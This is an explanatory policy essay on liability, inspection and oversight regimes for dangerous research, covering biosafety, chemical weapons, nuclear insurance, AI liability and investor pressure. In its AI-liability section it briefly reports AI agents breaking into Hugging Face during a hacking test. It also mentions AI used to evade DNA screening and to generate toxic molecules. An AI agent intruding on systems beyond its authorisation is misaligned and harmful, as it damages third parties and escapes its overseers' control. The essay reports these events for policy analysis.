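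Even at a university, whether anyone reviews an experiment can depend on who funds it. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined an early strain of the COVID-19 virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The combined virus killed eight of ten infected mice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, asked why it had not heard about the experiment in advance. The university answered that it did not need NIH's approval because it had paid for the work itself.

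A local government can close this gap. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance on genetic engineering in 1977 and later required private companies to obtain a permit and follow NIH's safety guidelines. The permits evidently did not drive the industry away, since the city became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

Federal policy on high-risk biological research has changed twice since 2024. In May 2024, the White House issued a policy that combined two older review systems, one for research with obvious potential for misuse and one for experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had already prepared for it when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research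 and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

The science office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), almost 11 months late.

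*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Such research makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, and could have serious consequences for society. Research that might produce such a result may go ahead only after an independent body has reviewed it. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces such a result must stop and report it within 24 hours.

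The older rules relied on a short list of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for an association of scientific societies, describes a new policy that instead bases review on what an experiment could lead to. Reviewers can now catch dangerous experiments on unlisted microbes. However, two sensible committees may disagree about what could happen, and a company will find it harder to know in advance whether it needs a review.

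A private company's obligations depend largely on whether it takes any federal life-sciences money. A company that does must screen all its biological research, including projects it pays for itself, and report the risky ones to its main funding agency every year. The policy doesn't prohibit the privately funded projects. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and is warned that it might otherwise lose the chance of federal funding later. The U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research would take an act of Congress.

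The penalties also depend on government funding. A violator can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Funding agreements must also state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay. This makes it easier to sue violators under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and rewards whistleblowers. These penalties are a serious threat to a university or a big vaccine maker, but not to a small firm that has never applied for a grant.

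### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people in lab coats, refrigerators full of samples and nearly 1,000 mice. The company, Prestige Biotech, had taken over the assets of a failed firm that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests.

The containers had labels for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis and other infectious agents. The CDC inspected the site in 2023 and counted at least 20 potentially infectious agents. It reported no evidence of select agents, but it didn't test the samples. A congressional committee later severely criticised the CDC for not testing them, partly because a local official had seen a freezer labelled "Ebola", which is a select agent. The county destroyed the samples, so nobody can now establish what was in them.

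Most of the pathogens named on the labels are not select agents, and Prestige Biotech did not depend on federal grants. It therefore did not have to register with the select agent programme or submit its experiments to a federal funder. Local officials used building, health and fire codes to get in. In 2023 federal prosecutors charged the man behind the company, Jia Bei Zhu, with selling unapproved medical tests and lying to investigators. In January 2026 the FBI and Las Vegas police searched a house linked to him and found refrigerators containing vials of unidentified liquid.

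It is unclear whether the Reedley laboratory ever threatened the public, and it may simply have been a badly run test-kit business. It is still worrying that the authorities found it because of a hose, since they might not have detected a more carefully run laboratory.

Select agents also turn up where nobody has registered them. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a secondary summary of a federal notice, reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003. Many are probably forgotten samples, like the vials of smallpox that a government scientist found in a storage room near Washington in 2014. Britain requires more in advance. The same 2001 Act that bans private nuclear weapons there requires anyone who keeps a listed pathogen to notify the government, and it lets the police demand the names of people with access and order better security.

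### Buying DNA by post

A laboratory can order synthetic DNA online and receive it within days. The select agent rules cover complete genetic material that could produce certain listed viruses, but generally not short fragments of it. A buyer with enough skill could order the fragments and join them. A careful supplier therefore compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences, checks who the customer is, and has an expert review anything suspicious.

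Large gene synthesis suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. They formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members say they account for most of the world's capacity. But screening costs money and annoys customers, who can switch to a competitor that screens less, so some large suppliers have supported a legal requirement to screen.

Voluntary screening can also fail badly. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and that 36 had shipped them. The fragments were harmless on their own and the order came from an apparently respectable organisation, so the test doesn't prove that a terrorist would have succeeded as often. Still, screening should detect orders for pieces of a virus that killed tens of millions of people.

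The United States has again tried to promote screening through its research funding. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, but Executive Order 14292 called for a revised version within 90 days, and that deadline passed in August 2025 without one. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all suppliers to screen. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies selling synthetic DNA in the EU to check sequences and customers, regardless of who funds the research. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

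### Three lists of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also covers unlisted toxic chemicals, but which plants must report and which ones inspectors visit depends on lists. The treaty has three, called schedules, and a broad category for other organic chemicals. The table gives the main thresholds per plant per year. Three toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 have much lower thresholds.

| Category | Typical example | Company must declare | Routine inspections | Usual notice |
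|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with few civil uses | Sarin | Above 100 grams, for medicine or research | All declared sites | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: ingredients of weapons with some civil uses | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 tonne | Above 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

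An ink manufacturer that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must report that use to its government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors can then visit for up to four days. They compare the company's records with the equipment and the stock, look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, and check whether any thiodiglycol has gone missing.

In the last years before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. About 5,000 plants were subject to inspection, so the average plant would be inspected roughly once every 20 years. The OPCW inspects Schedule 1 and 2 plants much more often, but most of the inspections were at plants in the fourth category, because there are thousands of them and some could switch fairly easily to making weapons.

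Chemical companies worried that inspectors would steal their recipes. The treaty lets a company cover up equipment and papers unrelated to the inspection, as long as it answers the inspectors' questions in some other way. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set the software to recognise only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they do not learn what else the company makes. The agreed routes through Urenco's centrifuge halls serve the same purpose.

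American law adds its own protections. A company may refuse entry, and the government then needs a warrant. No sample may leave the country, and the President may block an inspection that could threaten national security. The last two conditions protect American companies, but every other government can use them as an excuse to demand the same.

A government that suspects another country of cheating can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that country's territory, at declared or undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues list this among the OPCW's main powers. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing. Routine inspections cover only declared plants. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, hid part of its programme and went on using sarin. Its forces also dropped chlorine, which is not on the treaty's schedules because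 the world uses enormous amounts of it to purify water and make plastics.

### Why the industry wanted the treaty

The American chemical industry helped write these rules. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators for more than a decade, and member companies let officials practise inspections at their plants. In 1997 the association lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

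Part of the reason was embarrassment that Western companies had sold Iraq many of the ingredients for the mustard gas and nerve agents it used against Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, shipped Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, some of it from an American manufacturer, and a Dutch court later convicted him of complicity in war crimes. Respectable companies wanted a way to show that they were different from such suppliers.

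The companies also had money at stake. The treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that have not joined it, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, the industry would have lost customers abroad, and its foreign plants would still have had to admit inspectors.

Donald Rumsfeld, who ran a drug company between his two terms as Defense Secretary, testified against ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. He argued that large companies cope with regulation more easily than small ones, which have fewer lawyers and less money for paperwork. That is a fair warning about any industry that asks for rules, since the rules may also keep out its competitors. But the treaty's thresholds exempted most small users, and the wave of industrial espionage that opponents predicted has not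 come to light. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

### How America stopped checking its chemical plants

The treaty covers weapons production, not site security. In 2006, Congress created a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or blowing up a plant. It applied to about 300 chemicals, including chlorine and some fertilisers. Sites that held more than a set amount had to report it, and the Department of Homeland Security classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk. Those sites had to write a security plan, admit federal inspectors and let the government check workers' names against its terrorist watchlist.

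The programme relied on companies to report their own chemicals. In April 2013 a fire set off ammonium nitrate at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, and the explosion killed 15 people. The company had stored hundreds of times the reporting threshold but had never told the department. Better security might not have prevented the fire, but the case showed that inspectors could miss a large stock of explosive material in the middle of a town.

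Congress had always set the programme to expire unless it voted for an extension. In July 2023 the House passed an extension by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul objected because he wanted a review of whether the programme duplicated other rules. The programme lapsed on 28 July. Federal inspectors lost their right to enter, and companies lost access to the watchlist check, which had covered about 9,000 names a month. The government said that before the lapse more than a third of its inspections had found at least one security gap.

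Many companies had spent heavily on the required measures, and the industry's main associations asked Congress to bring the programme back. Congress had not done so by the start of 2026. The government offers free advice and voluntary visits, and the Environmental Protection Agency's accident rules still apply, but a company can now save money on guards without breaking this law. The NRC's powers over nuclear plants have no such expiry date, so one senator could not have ended them by objecting to a vote.

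### When there is nothing to inspect

Inspectors can count vials of anthrax or weigh a drum of thiodiglycol, and most companies that hold them are fairly easy to find. Inspection works much less well when the danger lies in a method. In 2017 news emerged that the virologist David Evans and his colleagues in Canada had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by post. Tonix, an American drug company, funded the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to make people seriously ill, but the published method could help someone build smallpox, and inspectors cannot withdraw it once other scientists have read it.

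The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, such as designing a new biological agent on a computer, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The rules begin to apply when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments. There are good reasons to be cautious about a ban, since the same design software helps to find vaccines and a ban would be hard to enforce on anyone with a laptop.

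Design software can also get around the lists that screeners use. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins so that their genetic sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Screening programs missed many of the new versions. After the developers updated the programs, they caught an average of 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have been dangerous.

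The rules on chemicals have the same weakness. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used AI to find new drugs and normally told the software to avoid toxic molecules. For a conference in 2021, its scientists reversed that instruction. In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown ones that it predicted would be even more poisonous. The company had made none of them, so it had nothing to declare.

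## Who pays when something goes wrong?

Lists and inspections will always miss something, so governments also have to decide who compensates the victims of an accident. A company can't pay more than it owns, and its creditors normally can't take its shareholders' personal assets. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it could pay for.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $200 billion disaster, and a $50 million safety system would remove that risk. The expected harm is $200 million, so the system is worth buying from society's point of view. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it saves money by leaving the system out.

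### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American electricity companies did not want to build reactors that might bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cap the companies' liability and make sure victims could collect compensation up to the cap. The scheme has two layers of cover.

The first is ordinary insurance. The owner of a large reactor must buy as much liability cover as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. A single pool of insurers sells it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a reactor cannot claim on its home insurance.

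The second layer comes from the rest of the industry. If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This is a "retrospective premium", because nobody owes it until an accident has happened. The pool has 95 reactors, including one in California that closed in 1992. If the money still falls short, each owner may owe a surcharge of 5 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) works out the total in this way:

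- insurance for the site: $0.5 billion
- retrospective premiums: 95 × $158 million, or about $15.0 billion
- surcharge: 5 percent of the premiums, or about $0.75 billion
- total: about $16.3 billion

Most of this money has yet to be collected from reactor owners. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years and would depend on the owners being able to pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's auditors, looked at this problem because limited liability companies had been acquiring reactors, and a parent company does not normally have to pay such a subsidiary's debts.

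If damage exceeds $16.3 billion, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident in the United States would be about $48 billion, because each reactor would trigger its own round of premiums. Japan sets no cap on an operator's liability, but its government had to step in because the operator could not pay that much.

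Reactors below 100 megawatts do not belong to the shared pool. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors might need only one policy of up to $74 million. The government would pay further claims until the total reached $560 million, the limit on liability. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would need the full $500 million of insurance and would have to contribute to the pool after accidents at other plants. This gives designers of small reactors an incentive to stay just under 100 megawatts.

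### What the victims get in return

Reactor owners accept all liability for an accident, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused it. After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", they must also waive most of their legal defences, so a company cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful. Victims still have to show that the radiation caused their losses, which is easy for an evacuated shopkeeper but very hard for someone who develops cancer 15 years later.

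The scheme's largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced the families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, which some did. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

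The last lawsuit over the Three Mile Island accident ended in 2003. Insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available in the first layer of insurance at the time, so other reactor owners never had to contribute. The NRC had decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the company kept its legal defences. The courts dismissed about 2,000 claims of radiation injury for lack of evidence.

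The plant's operator received much more than the neighbours did. According to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, insurers paid the operator $300 million for damage to its property. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, so the NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage on their own sites.

### The contractors' indemnity

The companies that run the nuclear weapons plants have a better deal. The Department of Energy indemnifies them for their entire liability, up to a cap of $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. If a fire at Pantex spread plutonium over the farms around Amarillo, taxpayers would compensate the farmers. A contractor whose fee is around one percent of the budget would be unlikely to accept the job without this indemnity.

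The department can still fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees and directors who break them "knowingly and willfully" can face criminal penalties. But fines on a non-profit contractor cannot exceed the management fee paid under its contract. This limit protects non-profits such as the team at Los Alamos, where a plutonium accident could be extremely serious.

### A subsidy, or a reason to watch the neighbours?

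Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy, because reactor owners would have to pay for much more insurance if they were liable for the worst accidents. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. Ignoring inflation, the highest figure is more than 35 times the lowest, mainly because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is.

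Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would from suing a bankrupt company. They also argue that the second layer makes the owners watch each other, since one company's carelessness can cost the others up to $166 million for each reactor they own. Insurers add to this pressure by taking the industry's own safety grades into account.

The cap probably does little to make owners careless, because they already have good reason to avoid losing a reactor in a meltdown. Three Mile Island's owner lost one that had been in commercial service for three months. The cap has more effect on whether companies build reactors at all. If they had to insure against the worst accident, some reactors would not be worth building. Critics would regard that as the market working properly, but the scheme's supporters would say the country had lost a useful source of electricity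 because of an extremely unlikely event.

### What a victim of AI can claim today

No similar scheme exists for AI, so an American harmed by an AI system has to rely mostly on ordinary tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongs. The main question is whether the victim must prove negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or the developer is strictly liable and must pay however careful it was. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, the victim would have to show what the developer did wrong in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model, and there is little agreement on what reasonable care means for a frontier developer.

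Courts have been more open to claims that a chatbot is a defective product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over her son's suicide. The companies argued that a chatbot is a service, which would have ruled out product liability, but the judge let the case go ahead. Loughran and Jones explain in *Artificial intelligence on trial* that the alleged defects were in the design, such as the lack of age checks. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

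A stranger harmed by an AI agent, a system that acts autonomously on other people's computers, is in a weaker position. The developer trained the model, another company may have adapted it, and someone else gave it instructions, so each can blame the others. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the incident.

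The Trump administration nevertheless prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks consider existing law more effective. Their view is less convincing because the law is unsettled, with few precedents on who pays for the acts of an AI agent. A developer cannot easily adjust its safety spending to the risk of lawsuits if its lawyers can't estimate that risk.

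The European Union has gone further with a new directive that, from December 2026, makes it easier for people to claim compensation for defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. The directive covers only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies, but the Price-Anderson Act gave victims another source of compensation. A business harmed by an AI system might get no payment from either its own insurer or the developer's.

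### The bills in Congress

Several bills would make it easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Grounds for a claim would include defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and private victims could sue, as could federal and state attorneys general. The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

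Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would cover financial and psychological harm as well as injuries. Claimants normally have to show that a safer design was possible, but they would not have to if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability.

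The newest proposals respond to AI agents that hack. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The bill would also cover anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage by hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Recklessness usually means seeing a risk and ignoring it, so courts would have to work out how software can be reckless.

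Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison. That threat might influence them more than damages, which the company pays. But prosecutors would have to prove what an individual executive knew about a particular model.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a draft from October 2026, focuses on compensation. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That would help people who never agreed to use the product. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government makes the scope and timing of any such law uncertain.

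Other proposals would give developers immunity from some lawsuits in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Haykel (2025) calls this the "carrot" in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed such a safe harbour in 2025 for AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. NBC News reports that it would not protect developers who acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

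A safe harbour makes sense when a trained professional can check the software's answer, as a doctor can check a suggested diagnosis. It makes much less sense for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, because the victim cannot check anything. Haykel also describes a "net", a fund that pays victims quickly without establishing fault. This would help victims but would not make developers more careful unless each developer's contribution depended on its safety record.

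### Adapting the nuclear scheme

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, a researcher who works for an AI insurance company, proposes something close to Price-Anderson for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped well above what it could pay by itself.

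Trout argues that compulsory insurance would also correct for developers' optimism. The companies that lead a risky field tend to be those that underestimate its risks most, and a premium makes them pay for the danger now. Because a single catastrophe could cost insurers so much, he expects them to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

Insurers do not always behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites critics who found that some insurers underprice risks to win customers or encourage box-ticking. Trout therefore proposes one specialised insurer for the few major developers, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. It would cover only catastrophic risks, and developers could not meet the requirement to buy AI insurance by using their own subsidiaries. Trout's employer might benefit from such a requirement, though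 he says it did not fund the research.

Sharing the cost of an accident would be harder for AI developers than for reactor owners. Price-Anderson spreads its second layer over 95 reactors, but there are only about five American frontier developers, so each would have to contribute about $3.2 billion to raise $16 billion. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, and raising $200 billion would already take $40 billion from each company. Google's parent company might be able to pay that, but a developer that still relies on investors to pay for its computers might not survive a bill for another company's accident.

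Insurance against AI disasters is also hard to price. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps fail and what happens next, but nobody has a similar model of how an AI system might cause a disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes even over what counts as an AI incident. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack he could have planned without it, the insurer and the victims will disagree about whether the model caused the harm.

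### Punishing the near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to deal with disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A developer whose model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe would pay for the actual harm, plus a sum for the risk it had run. In simplified form:

punitive damages = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ probability of the small accident

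Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a small accident of the same kind. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer's expected liability equal that amount, a court would have to award $10 billion if the small accident happened. The prospect of that award would give the developer a reason to prevent the catastrophe while it still has money to lose.

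But if the chance of catastrophe is really one in 100,000, the award should be $100 billion, and a jury has no good way to choose between the two. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual harm, so an accident that did $5 million of damage would normally produce an award of less than $50 million. And somebody must suffer at least a small loss before anyone can sue, so a developer would pay nothing for a dangerous failure that it catches inside its own laboratory.

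Congress has moved in the other direction on nuclear power. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages in the case of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium from a private fuel plant in Oklahoma. Four years later, Congress banned such damages in nuclear cases where the government would have to pay them under an indemnity. In those cases, the damages would do little to punish the company because taxpayers would pay them.

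### Harms that money cannot repair

Compensation requires a living victim, a solvent payer and working courts. Insurance could pay to rebuild a hospital's computer system after an attack, but it could not undo patients' deaths. If an engineered pandemic killed hundreds of millions of people, insurers and governments would probably run out of money at the same time, and if humanity went extinct, there would be nobody to compensate.

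The economist Jeffrey Sachs uses this point to question whether frontier developers should have limited liability. Writing on Common Dreams before Anthropic listed its shares, he argued that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or some other arrangement covers the harm a company does to outsiders. Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which no fund could cover. Sachs wanted Congress to halt share offerings by frontier developers until it had created a federal licence, with independent testing before release and a power to stop training.

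He also worried about the political effects of a listing. Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, and could not cancel about 80 percent of it. Once pension funds own the shares, he argued, millions of households will have a financial reason to oppose any slowdown. Congress did not act, and the listing went ahead in November 2026. Later that month, Anthropic postponed training its next model, which shows that a listed company can still delay, but a delay of a few weeks is a weak test of his prediction.

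Sachs would also make directors personally liable if they certify a model as safe without proper care or override safety findings, and would not let the company or its insurers pay on their behalf. Directors could not pay for a catastrophe either, but they would have more to lose from certifying a model carelessly. Cautious people might then refuse to join the board, leaving the seats to those who think the danger is exaggerated.

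## What do reputation and peer pressure add to the law?

A company that has little to fear from lawsuits may still worry about its customers, investors, employees and competitors. Customers and investors have tried to make companies give up nuclear weapons work, with little measurable effect. Employees have occasionally made an AI company drop a contract, though they have also pushed in the other direction. Nuclear power companies have the best record, because they began to inspect each other after the Three Mile Island accident, but they also had a regulator that could close their plants.

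### The boycott of General Electric

In June 1986 INFACT, a Boston campaign group, asked Americans to stop buying General Electric's light bulbs and appliances until the company stopped making nuclear weapons. INFACT had already run a six-year boycott of Nestlé over baby formula. Unions, religious groups, health associations and some GE shareholders backed the GE boycott, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boycott Launched to Halt GE Nuclear Arms Production*. GE had taken over Hanford when DuPont left, and it still made parts for many weapons. By INFACT's figures, GE's main nuclear weapons contracts were worth $2.2 billion in 1980 and $6.8 billion in 1986 (Multinational Monitor, *General Electric*, 1988).

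A shopper who switches light bulb brands costs GE very little, so INFACT also concentrated on hospitals, which buy scanners. Its director later told Multinational Monitor (2001) that the contradiction between life-saving equipment and nuclear weapons was especially obvious there. Diagnostic Imaging's *Oscar kicks up GE boycott effort* (1992) reported that by April 1992 INFACT was listing 34 hospitals that had bought $43 million of equipment from GE's competitors in support of the boycott. Two years earlier, the list had five hospitals and $2.76 million. INFACT's short documentary about GE won the Oscar mentioned in the title.

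In November 1992 GE agreed to sell its aerospace division, which made its weapons parts, to Martin Marietta for $3.05 billion. The sale closed the following April, and INFACT declared victory and ended the boycott.

The timing fits, and the campaign had certainly become a nuisance. INFACT, later renamed Corporate Accountability, says in *Boycott stops GE's nuclear weapons business* (1993) that Safeway and Target began to stock other companies' bulbs. But most of the evidence that the boycott hurt GE comes from its organizers. For example, INFACT estimated that more than 3 million people were taking part, while just over 270,000 had signed pledges by the start of 1989, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Dark Side of GE* (1989).

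The lost sales also look too small to explain why GE sold its aerospace division. They came to $43 million over several years, less than a tenth of one percent of GE's revenue in a single year, which was about $60 billion. The division made a profit of $655 million in 1991, according to The Washington Post's *Martin Marietta Reportedly to Acquire Part of GE Aerospace Division* (1992), and a company would not normally give that up to win back a few dozen hospitals.

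GE gave business reasons for the sale. Kramer (1992), in *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi*, quoted its chief executive, Jack Welch, on his policy of keeping only businesses that were first or second in their markets or could get there. A spokesman linked the sale to the poor outlook for defence. The Cold War had ended, and many arms companies were leaving the business or buying their competitors. GE had sold its consumer electronics business in a similar way in 1987. The boycott may have made the decision easier, but GE would probably have sold the unit anyway.

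GE did not leave the weapons business completely either. It took part of the sale price in Martin Marietta shares, which it kept until 1997, and got two seats on the company's board. Its engines still power the B-2 bomber, which carries nuclear bombs. In *General Electric on parole*, Burch (1993) celebrated the sale but admitted that GE had not met two of the campaign's key demands.

The same factories kept making the same parts for Martin Marietta, which sold almost nothing to the public. A consumer boycott can therefore move dangerous work to a company without a famous brand, where the next boycott will have even less effect.

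### Norway's list

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest at about $2.3 trillion, has refused for some 20 years to invest in companies that make nuclear weapons or their key parts. ICAN (2026), a campaign against nuclear weapons, lists 14 excluded companies, ten of them American. They include Lockheed Martin, Boeing and several firms that help run American nuclear weapons plants, such as Honeywell, Fluor and BWXT. Bechtel does the same kind of work but is privately owned, so the fund has no shares in it to sell.

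The fund originally excluded Honeywell for its part in nuclear testing. Honeywell appears to have stopped that work, but the fund continued to exclude it because it also helped produce tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads.

Many other investors have similar rules. *Don't Bank on the Bomb* counted 109 policies against nuclear weapons producers in July 2023, up from 101 in January 2022. But far more money remains invested in these producers. In April 2026, PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race* found 301 financial institutions with significant ties to 25 producers, up from 260 in the previous edition. The institutions held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds, an increase of more than $195 billion since that edition, probably due in part to higher share prices. They had also provided almost $300 billion in loans and underwriting since January 2023. These figures overstate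 the funding for nuclear weapons because many of the producers mostly make other things.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made defence companies more respectable, and by mid-2025 some European investors were dropping their exclusions. Norway's parliament voted in November 2025 to pause ethical divestment, but for a different reason. In August, the country's oil fund had sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers in Gaza. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and a former head of NATO, feared that the same reasoning would force the fund to sell up to $230 billion of technology shares, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025).

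The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) still allow the fund's ethics council to identify a company that makes nuclear weapons, but the fund may use that information only in its dealings with the company as a shareholder. The fund cannot exclude any more companies, though it can lift existing exclusions.

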